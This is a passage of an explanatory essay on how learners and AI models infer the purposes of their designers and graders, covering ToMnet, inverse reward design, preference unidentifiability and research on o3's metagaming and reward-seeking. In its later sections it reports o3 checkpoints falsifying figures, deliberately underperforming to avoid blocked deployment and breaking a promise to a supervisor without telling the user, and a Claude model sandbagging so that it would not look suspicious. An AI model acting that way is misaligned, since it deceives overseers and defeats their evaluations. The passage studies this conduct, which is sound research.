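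The researchers then trained ToMnet on 120 agents that were themselves neural networks. They made four agents from each of 30 separately trained networks by relabelling the objects, so that each of the four sought a different object. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. On 120 new agents, ToMnet's log loss for the next move was 0.73, compared with 1.12 for a version without the two summaries. ToMnet also revealed that some of the agents without memory followed the walls clockwise and others anticlockwise, which the researchers hadn't known.

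*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the large amount of training data as one of ToMnet's limitations. The amount is especially large given how simple the mazes were. A learner trained on mazes from a single builder sees only one agent, and only through those mazes, so it has little chance of learning a prior over builders.

### Predicting an agent that is wrong about the maze

ToMnet learned something that looks more like a model of minds than a tally of behaviour. In one task, agents had to visit a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent reached the star, the objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places. Agents could see only the 5 × 5 area around them, so if the swap happened out of sight, they headed for where they had last seen their object. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including the swap, and still predicted that these agents would go to the old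 place.

The predictions were similar when ToMnet had trained only on mazes without swaps, so it can't have memorised how agents respond to them. The swap test resembles the part of the changed-goal test in which the chooser's knowledge changes. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet had learned that distant changes matter less to an agent's next move. Consistent with this, it predicted that changes far out of sight would have some effect. But when agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred the differences from their past behaviour and adjusted its predictions, which a single rule about distance couldn't do.

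A change of goal is harder for ToMnet. As with the coin-tossing networks, nobody can tell it about the change, so it would have to see the agent behave differently first.

Large language models learn about agents from text, much of which is about what people want, know and get wrong. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that such models have internal representations of what different characters believe. If so, a language model is like the learner that can use a ready-made concept for 10 bits, while a network trained only on mazes would have to encode the concept from scratch. Having the concept shortens the description of a designer model, but the language model still needs a reason to apply it to its own tasks.

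### Whether any mechanism can pass for an agent

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raise the more basic objection that behaviour alone may not be enough to separate agents from other systems, even in principle. They ask whether a system's behaviour is the best possible for some goal in some environment the system might believe it is in. Every system passes this test at least trivially, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success is impossible. They also prove that if a system's behaviour contains no randomness, some goal and set of beliefs make that behaviour the only best one.

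*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves this by constructing a suitable belief. Suppose the triangle that runs in circles believes that each step has a three in four chance of success as long as it keeps circling, and that after one wrong move it can never succeed again. Its goal is to succeed at least once. It is certain to succeed if it circles forever, but if it leaves the circle on its third move, it has had only three chances and fails one time in 64. A rational agent with this belief would therefore run in circles, and an observer could explain a stone or a thermostat in the same way.

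The effect on Orseau and colleagues' test depends on how much the observer penalizes such beliefs. Suppose the observer adds one goal fitted to each of the 280 trillion tables, gives these goals half of the agent mixture's prior, and lets the agents make mistakes the same way the devices do. If the observer doesn't penalize planning, the odds in favor of the circling triangle being a device fall from 290 million to 1 to about 2 to 1. This is a serious problem for any version of the test that accepts all goals and doesn't penalize planning.

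The problem goes away once the bits needed to describe the planner are counted. A made-to-measure goal has to specify the right move in every situation, so it contains the whole table, and its full description is as long as the table plus the planner. Even if the planner took only 10 bits, as in the maze example, the plain table would be favoured by about a thousand to one. At 2,000 bits, the made-to-measure goal would have almost no chance. A goal such as "reach the magenta balloon" can beat the table because it is much shorter than the moves it explains.

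McGregor and colleagues also assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Such an observer has nothing left to predict, but a learner that has seen 40 tasks does. A goal constructed to fit the table can't help the learner predict, because it only repeats what the table already contains. The goal "reach the magenta balloon" lets the learner predict the triangle's moves from any starting point, and in mazes the learner has never seen.

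They agree that their tailored goals would rarely be a useful explanation, and suspect that a better account would consider a system's limited memory and reasoning. Such limits can change which behaviour looks purposeful. In one example, a driver with no memory has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. The driver's best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. An observer who didn't know the driver had no memory could mistake this for aimless driving.

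The objection still largely applies to beliefs. In Orseau and colleagues' grid the agent knows the map, but a task designer may be wrong about the learner. Suppose a builder always puts the exit on the left. The builder may believe the left is the learner's weak side and want it to practise, or believe the left is its strong side and want to impress visitors. The learner can't distinguish these explanations by seeing more mazes with the exit on the left. To do that, it needs to know something about the builder's beliefs, for example that the builder has seen its scores for each side.

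## A robot that treats its reward as its designer's imperfect instruction

The observer in the grid world had to work out whether there was an agent at all. A robot with a *reward function*, a formula that scores what it does, can assume it has a designer, because somebody wrote the formula. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of success, as robots usually do.

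### The lava example

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to travel to a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward gives points for reaching the target quickly and deducts points for crossing grass. She never thinks of lava, so she includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava because that is the shortest route.

A robot with a model of Alice can instead reason that she had only grass and dirt in mind, and that a lava penalty would not have changed the routes there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. It would have been strong evidence if the places she had in mind had contained lava.

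Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The learner who saw example *a* from a teacher made the same kind of inference. Both inferences work only if the speaker or teacher considered the alternative.

### The posterior, term by term

A reward here is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A route's score is each weight times its feature, added up. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, w* the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ the maps she had in mind. The robot assumes that

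P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ (phi) holds the average features of the routes that w̃ would produce on M̃. The product w*·φ̃ is how good those routes are by Alice's real standards, so she is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on her maps. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she wants some particular w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- P(w) is the robot's prior for w.
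- w·φ̃ is how well her reward would have worked on her maps if w were what she wanted.
- β (beta) is how good she is at writing rewards. At β = 0 her reward tells the robot nothing, and a large β means that she nearly always picks one of the best.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ̃) over every reward she could have written. Dividing by it stops a w that scores all routes highly from looking likely for that reason alone.

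Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and β is 1. Alice either doesn't mind lava or counts each lava cell as a loss of 5 points, and the robot gives the second possibility a 20% chance. She could write a reward with or without a lava penalty, and she writes the one without.

If the designer's map had no lava, both rewards take the robot to the target in four steps, for 6 points. She was then equally likely to write either one whether or not she minds lava, so the chance that she minds it stays at 20%.

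If her map had one lava cell on the shortest route, the two rewards lead to different routes:

| What Alice wants | Without a penalty, the robot crosses in 4 steps | With a penalty, it goes round in 6 steps | Chance that she leaves the penalty out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind lava | 6 points | 4 points | 88% |
| She minds lava | 1 point | 4 points | 4.7% |

The chance that Alice minds lava is now 0.2 × 0.047 / (0.2 × 0.047 + 0.8 × 0.88), or about 1.3%. The same written reward leads to different conclusions because she had a different map in mind.

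Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If there is a 20% chance that she minds, crossing earns 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 points on average and going round earns 4, so a robot that maximises the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. With 20 samples, there is a 99% chance that at least one reward penalises lava, and the robot then goes round. If the chance that she minds is 1.3%, the chance of drawing such a reward is only 23%, so the robot usually crosses.

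### Tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested this in a grid they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that inferred the true reward, and measured how often each entered lava.

In the first version, the robots had a separate indicator for each terrain. In the second, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward might rely on either sensor. The training map gave no evidence of which one Alice would have trusted, so the inferring robots headed for the target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, they avoided lava more than the literal robot did.

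The two harder versions gave the robots no terrain indicators, only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. When the researchers fitted the reward directly to those numbers, the results were much the same as before. When they first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the robots did worse. The classifier had no label for lava and could easily label a lava cell as a target.

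These experiments test the inference but not the assumption about designers, because the written rewards didn't come from people trying to say what they wanted. In the first two versions, the researchers picked the rewards at random.

### What the researchers supplied by hand

The robot did not discover that it had a designer. The researchers gave it most of the model:

- *The designer's maps.* The robot received the training map and the information that Alice had written her reward for it.
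- *A near-optimal designer.* The formula assumes that she usually picks rewards that work well on her maps, and that her mistakes are random.
- *The possible rewards.* The robot considered only weighted sums of the features it had. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably none of these sums would match what Alice wants.
- *A planner.* To calculate Z(w), the robot has to work out the routes that each alternative reward would produce. This is too slow to do exactly, so the researchers used approximations.

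The programmers therefore paid the cost of the planner, which a narrow learner would have had to write for itself.

Later work dealt with the first item in two ways. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program combined these into a distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that picks new environments to show the designer. The most useful environments weren't always those that looked difficult. One was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the written reward made a self-driving car crash. With a simulated designer, the method did better than using the written reward or picking environments at random or by difficulty (p < 0.05).

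### The same tasks for opposite purposes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of a near-optimal designer. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

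Suppose a tutor gives a learner either a hard or an easy puzzle each day. The learner gains skill only from the hard one. The tutor knows this and always chooses the hard one.

| What the tutor wants | Tutor picks what serves the aim best | Tutor picks what serves the aim worst |
|---|---|---|
| The learner to improve | hard | easy |
| The learner to stay weak | easy | hard |

Two opposite purposes fit the tutor's choices. If the easy puzzle became the more useful one, the tutor would switch to it under either purpose. Asking the tutor doesn't help either, because the answer is more behaviour that either purpose could explain. This learner knows what the tutor believes, unlike the learner whose builder always put the exit on the left, but it still can't tell which purpose the tutor has.

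Inverse reward design has the same ambiguity. If w and β both change sign, β × w·φ̃ stays the same, and so does Z(w). The model therefore fits equally well whether Alice wants the robot to reach the target and writes good rewards, or wants it to stay away and reliably writes rewards that backfire. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out the second possibility.

Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons why the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour might not be the shortest, even though the goal "reach the magenta balloon" was shorter than the table of moves. First, some useless explanations are very short once the behaviour itself has been described, such as that the person wants nothing and behaves this way anyway, or that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. Second, they argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it must also contain detailed information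 about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Second, every sensible explanation has a reversed version of about the same length, because reversing it takes only two minus signs. If the signs add two bits in total, the sensible version is only four times as likely as the reversed one, and watching the person for longer doesn't raise that ratio. In a language with a shorter word for "minimise" than for "maximise", the reversed version might be shorter.

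The first reason is weaker than the second. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, and critics have replied that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description might well include people's real aims and biases. This reply does not rule out the reversed version.

Both versions predict the same puzzles, so the ambiguity matters to a system that tries to help but not to a learner that only predicts its next task. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction between Dennett's intentional stance and the stance people take to find out and satisfy someone's preferences.

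### Assumptions that settle the question

People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, which they call *normative assumptions*. That tutors usually achieve something close to what they want is one such assumption, and it is enough to rule out the reversed tutor. Other work uses different ones:

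- *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) starts with a planner that is nearly rational and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes.
- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. For the tutor, this would mean studying other tutors with known aims and assuming that this one is similar.
- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that the person starts out badly but improves with practice. They prove that some methods can recover the person's reward in this case, and that in other settings no such guarantee is possible.

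An observer who correctly models someone's biases can even learn more about their preferences than if the person were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever they value, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences. An over-optimistic person risks falling into the hole to reach the reward they like best, so the observer learns which reward that is.

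Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how someone decides in order to work out what they want. For example, a poker player with a very strong hand might bet against a confident opponent. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want the opponent to win and be judging by his confidence. An observer could tell which from her decision procedure if they knew what each part of it meant. But a robot can't usually inspect its designer's reasoning.

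### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how close designers come to the near-optimal designer in the formula. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, wrote rewards for a small game. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

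Even so, 53% of participants wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. The rewards worked 83% of the time when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% of the time when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, because many rewards were good evidence of what people wanted in some layouts and misleading in others.

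The mistakes followed a pattern, though. Most participants (83%) graded each state by how good it seemed, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to drink for ever if the food is nine steps from the water, even though the ranking looks reasonable. An agent that goes back and forth can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking back to the water and gains 2.7 on the next walk to the food. It averages about 0.13 points a step, and less if it gets thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that stays at the water, hungry, earns 0.3 on every step without thirst.

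A robot using the formula could make this worse. If it knew that the participant had the opposite-corner layout in mind and assumed a large β, it would infer that the participant wanted endless drinking. A better model would include the common mistake of grading states one at a time.

Participants also adapted their rewards to the learning method. Although every available algorithm could learn from the plain goal, 97% added hints, such as points for not being thirsty. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had tried another reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward written this way reflects both what the designer wanted and how they expected the algorithm to learn. Such trial and error is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports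 that all eight teams that described their process to the researchers had worked this way.

The study covered one simple game, and each session lasted an hour. Designers might do better with more time, but real tasks are much harder to describe than this game.

### Rewards and instructions since 2025

Language models now write many rewards, but those rewards are still imperfect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises the reward based on the results. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Hopping backwards earned a similar score. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Both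 raters co-wrote the study, but their ratings of the walking robots were almost unanimous.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the same premise as inverse reward design, that a written reward only approximates what its designer wants, but replaces much of the inference with questions. The method shows a person the behaviour produced by the written reward alongside that of a trusted reference policy, and asks which is better. It then changes the reward only where it was wrongly high. If Alice preferred the route round the lava, the method would lower the score for lava and leave the score for grass unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested follow-up questions, because a robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

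In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran three studies on whether people can learn to state their preferences the way a model assumes. This approach changes how people respond instead of correcting a wrong model of them.

Instructions to language models have the same gap. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a user's prompt leaves out part of what the user wants, including which options they have ruled out. Someone who asks for a faster program may not mention that its results must stay the same. An agent that treats the prompt as evidence of a purpose would keep them the same anyway.

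### The case against ignorance

Modeling its designer can make a system safer when its task is underspecified. Giving the robot in the lava example no information about people would keep it from reasoning about its designer. That would also make the robot more dangerous, because it would have no reason to doubt a reward that didn't mention lava.

This advantage is limited, though, because a simple rule to avoid any terrain missing from training would also keep the robot out of the lava, without a model of Alice. The rule fails if the robot has seen lava before but Alice didn't think of it when she wrote the reward. In that case, only a robot that knows which maps she had in mind has reason to doubt her reward on lava.

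The robot also needs only narrow knowledge. In Lavaland, it had Alice's map, a list of things she might want, and an estimate of how well she writes rewards. It did not know how she supervises it or when she would switch it off.

A system that tries to satisfy people's wishes could also decide to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a robot that is almost sure what a person wants but assigns a 1% chance to the possibility that whatever the person wants after being manipulated also counts. Suppose the robot can satisfy the person's present wishes to a value of 0.5. It could also give the person a new wish that is easy to satisfy completely, for a value of 1, while still satisfying the original wishes to 0.5. Manipulation then scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, slightly more than leaving the person alone. Making the robot better at inferring what people want now wouldn't prevent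 this unless it also ruled out the 1% possibility.

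## OpenAI's o3 and its growing attention to graders

The programmers of the Lavaland robot gave it a model of its designer. Large language models aren't given one, but they learn from their training text about people who set tests, and they could apply that knowledge to their own tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a useful case because researchers have compared its *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in training.

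### How a grader trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. In reinforcement learning, the model then receives tasks, such as programming problems. For each task, it writes its reasoning, known as the *chain of thought*, and then an answer. A *grader* scores the answer. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code, or another language model with a list of criteria.

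Training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely. If the model tries a problem eight times and passes twice, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Whatever reasoning came before a pass also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. If attempts that consider what the grader will check pass 30% of the time and other attempts pass 25%, training will favour reasoning about the grader a little on each problem, and it can do so on every kind of task that has a grader.

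The quantity that training raises is the average score:

Σ_x P(x) Σ_y π(y | x) × G(x, y)

Here x is a task, y is an output, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that output, and G is the grader's score. The average penalty for the coin-tossing networks depended only on the coins and the tosses, but here the average also depends on G, which the model usually can't see. A model that guesses G well can score higher, so training can reward it for representing the grader.

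The formula doesn't include the people who wrote the grader, just as Maya's and Tom's reasons for choosing their coins didn't affect the average penalty. Modeling the grader's writers could raise the score only by improving the guesses about G, for example on an unfamiliar kind of task.

A small network would have to learn what a grader is from scores alone. A language model has already learned about exams, software tests and AI companies from text, unless its developers filtered that text out. It can therefore encode a designer hypothesis in far fewer bits than the small network, like the maze learner that already had the concept of a person.

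Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found some evidence of this head start in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published copies from several stages of training. They compared the models' internal activity after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to sort ordinary chat messages from benchmark questions. This worked to some degree even in the base models, and better after the next stage of training.

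### A rise in reasoning about scoring

Having the concept of a test is different from bringing it up during a task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, studies a stretch of o3's capabilities-only reinforcement learning that came before any safety training.

The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation described in the prompt. It is broader than *evaluation awareness*, which is recognising that one is being tested. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether the task is a test. A metagaming model can also be wrong. For example,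 it may recognise an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards obedience, when it rewards refusing a dangerous request.

The alignment tests put the model in invented situations where it might gain from misbehaving. In one, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which upgrades it gets. A safety board that can refuse the upgrades then asks for a copy, and the test checks whether the model changes its answers. Over this stretch of training, the share of test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks in this stretch were about alignment.

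On capability tests, which were hard engineering problems, the model never wrote that its alignment was being tested. But metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by an automated monitor of the chains of thought, rose on both kinds of test. The model also looked for a grader in its working files more often.

In a test where the model must report readings that exceed a legal limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This doesn't fit one possible explanation for the rise, that the model was simply writing more and so touched on more subjects.

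Researchers also showed the model transcripts afterwards and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Its accuracy didn't improve significantly over this period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed how readily the model thought about tests, rather than its ability to recognise them.

Another comparison shows that the word "evaluation" alone didn't trigger the extra reasoning. The researchers told the model that a question set was an evaluation. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Reasoning about being evaluated grew over training only in the version where a high score would block deployment.

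The extra reasoning didn't make the model behave consistently better or worse. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned answers rose and fell during training and ended close to where it had started. The researchers found no sign of the villainous persona that some models adopt after training on bad behaviour. Successful cheating in the training tasks remained very rare.

### What alignment training changed

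OpenAI then gave o3 safety and alignment training before releasing it. The table shows the share of runs that contained metagaming for the last capabilities checkpoint and the released model.

| Test | Before alignment training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that can't be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| A report whose true figures bring a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |

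On the last two tests, misbehaviour moved in the same direction as metagaming. On the questions, the share of runs in which the model deliberately did badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the report, the share of runs with false figures fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The improvement on the report is hard to interpret because the model may have become honest for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell these apart.

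Training on scores alone does little to distinguish a model that tells the truth for the user's sake from one that tells the truth because it expects the grader to reward honesty, since both get the same score. If a model lies because it has misjudged the grader, a low score can push it towards valuing honesty or just correct its guess about what the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the guess may be easier to change.

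### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A chain of thought does not reliably show whether a model acts on its ideas about the grader, since a model can write about those ideas and ignore them, or act on them without writing anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests this by changing what a model has learned about the grader and observing what the model does. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scorer in training or in a test, or a monitor in real use.

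The simplest approach would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But models can treat such a statement as a trap. In one transcript, a model sided with users against a stated grader because it thought the real graders would reward that. The researchers instead taught the preference through further training on invented documents, in these steps:

1. They choose a matter of taste, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression (a "comprehension") or an explicit loop. Neither is more correct.
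2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions, and a language model expands this into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The same number of documents describe another party, such as users, who prefer loops.
3. They train one copy of the model on all these documents. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
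4. Both copies receive the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference.
5. The researchers subtract the share of comprehensions in the second copy's code from the share in the first copy's. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the users.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, because otherwise a copy could just imitate the models in the documents. They cover users as well as graders because a model that learned only that graders reward comprehensions might use them on the assumption that users like them too. A model that has also learned that users want loops can't be using comprehensions for the users' sake.

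The researchers repeated this at four checkpoints of o3's capabilities training. They compared every pair among four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law they expected to have little influence. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions.

Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, o3's preference for the grader over every other party grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less, so later checkpoints hadn't just become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two.

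### Promises to a supervisor

Code style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran the same experiment on honesty. The model gets a programming task that it can finish only with a forbidden tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool, so it can finish only by breaking its promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

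| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would show the opposite pattern, with more broken promises in the right-hand column. Learning that the grader rewards finishing instead of honesty roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The same pattern appeared in the test with the falsified report.

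The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed this rate, but learning that the grader rewards honesty greatly reduced it. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already expected graders to reward finished work. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after seeing either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which may have affected the late checkpoint too.

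In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the task's grader runs tests, that keeping its word would make them fail, and that the honesty rule therefore couldn't be what counted here. It broke the promise without telling the user.

To check the method, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this failure to the copy's training, and note that its preference had moved towards users.

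They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The gap in favour of the grader averaged 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, this training raised the average gap only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less strongly.

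All the evidence about growth over training comes from one run of one model, and the researchers needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked. Most of the tasks were short. Training on millions of words of fiction may also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with graders. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that later checkpoints are better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the change. The 87% comes from checkpoints that had received no safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that people could use.

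### How close this comes to the changed-goal test

Højmark and colleagues run something close to the changed-goal test, in which a system learns that the chooser's goal has changed and must adjust its predictions. Their documents describe a change in what the grader rewards, and the late checkpoint adjusts its behaviour on tasks that don't mention the change.

However, the method measures a model's behavior rather than its predictions, so a model that understood the grader very well but had no inclination to meet its criteria would show no gap. The growing gap could therefore mean that later checkpoints understood graders better, that they followed them more readily, or both.

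The change is also simpler than a change of goal. The documents describe an automatic grader and name the style it rewards. A model can respond correctly by learning that this grader gives higher marks for comprehensions, which is only a selection model. It doesn't need to know why anyone built the grader that way.

A stricter test would tell the model the grader's purpose but not the style it rewards. For example, the model could read in the documents that OpenAI built its grader to encourage code that beginners can read, with no mention of comprehensions or loops. A model that represents the people behind the grader should switch to loops, plainer names and more comments. If it then read that the code was for experts who want it as short as possible, it should switch back to comprehensions. A model that had only learned a list of scoring rules would have no reason to change its code in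 either case.

An early failure of the method hints that models can make such inferences. Before the researchers added a second party, they gave the copy that pleased OpenAI's leadership documents about a European law requiring comprehensions, which didn't mention the leadership. The copy reasoned that OpenAI's leaders care about complying with European law, concluded that they must want comprehensions, and wrote them. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a nuisance because it made the measurements impossible to interpret. For the question of designer models, it is more informative than a gap in favour of the grader.

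This is still weak evidence, because the copy was trained specifically to think about what the leadership wants and its behavior may reveal little about o3. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a newly taught preference can spill over from one party to another as a side effect of the training method. In that case, the copy might have used the reasoning about European law to explain a preference it had acquired in another way.

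### A scoring mechanism or people with purposes

The words o3 used for oversight are evidence about what it represented. While considering false figures in the report, the late checkpoint referred first to how "the evaluation" might classify its answer, and then to what "the training environment" might look for. The difference between the two hardly matters to a model that represents only a scoring mechanism, because both produce a score.

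The difference between training and evaluation should matter to a model that represents people, because someone who trains a model wants to change it, while someone who evaluates it wants to find out what it does, perhaps to decide whether to release it. A low score would then have different consequences in each case, just as the maze builder who wants to impress visitors picks different mazes from the one who wants the learner to practise.

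Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tried to shift the model's internal activity along the line between "evaluation" and "deployment". Its behaviour improved on some tests and worsened on others, and on some tests shifting the activity in either direction removed the misbehaviour. They conclude that this distinction isn't the one the model was using.

The wording may also be loose because the distinction itself has blurred. Companies monitor models in real use, build tests from real conversations, and could train on those conversations. A person in that position might also stop caring about the exact word and think only of "whoever is checking this".

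The name "Redwood" raises a similar problem. On the five alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", the company training it. It used the name for almost anything connected with deception, evaluation or alignment, and sometimes while recalling similar tasks that it may have made up. METR, which tests AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the evaluator, such as Redwood.

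If "Redwood" is just a label for tasks with a tempting lie and a watchful safety board, which occur together in text, it fits a distribution model. The name would be part of a designer model if it changed what o3 expected, for instance if o3 thought that Redwood would look for hidden cheating and that OpenAI would check whether the code runs. Counting words can't show whether it does. Even if o3 gets the name wrong, it could still have a designer model, since students can be mistaken about which teacher set an exam and still reason well about what the teacher wants.

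Other passages are harder to explain without reference to people. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model had seen answers that it shouldn't have had. It deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A test program doesn't become suspicious, so this reasoning involves a reader who would draw conclusions from the score. A researcher who worked with o3's late checkpoint has described something similar. When the checkpoint was told that people would review its reasoning if it followed a stray scoring hint, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff meant to scare it, which explains the statement by its writer's purpose.

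The same researcher describes reasoning that was nested several levels deep, of the form "they want me to think that they want me to think". A test that Højmark and colleagues report shows how this can go wrong. The prompt asks for an odd number, but a block of stray data in it describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A model could reason as follows:

- The user wants an odd number, so the answer should be odd.
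- The grader rewards even numbers, so it should be even.
- A tester planted the grader to see whether the model would abandon the user, so it should be odd.
- The tester expects the model to notice the trap and wants to see whether it takes the reward anyway, so it should be even.

Each step attributes a purpose to someone, as a designer model does, but each step also reverses the answer, and nothing in the prompt shows where to stop. A designer model is useful because it rules out some tasks and rewards. If the reasoning could justify either answer, something else must determine the choice, such as a learned preference for whatever looks most like a score. In the published example, the late checkpoint answered 4.

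There is therefore stronger evidence that o3 modelled the grader than that it modelled people with purposes. Its late checkpoint changed its behaviour when it learned that the grader rewarded something else. The evidence about people comes from scattered passages of reasoning, which may not have determined what it did.

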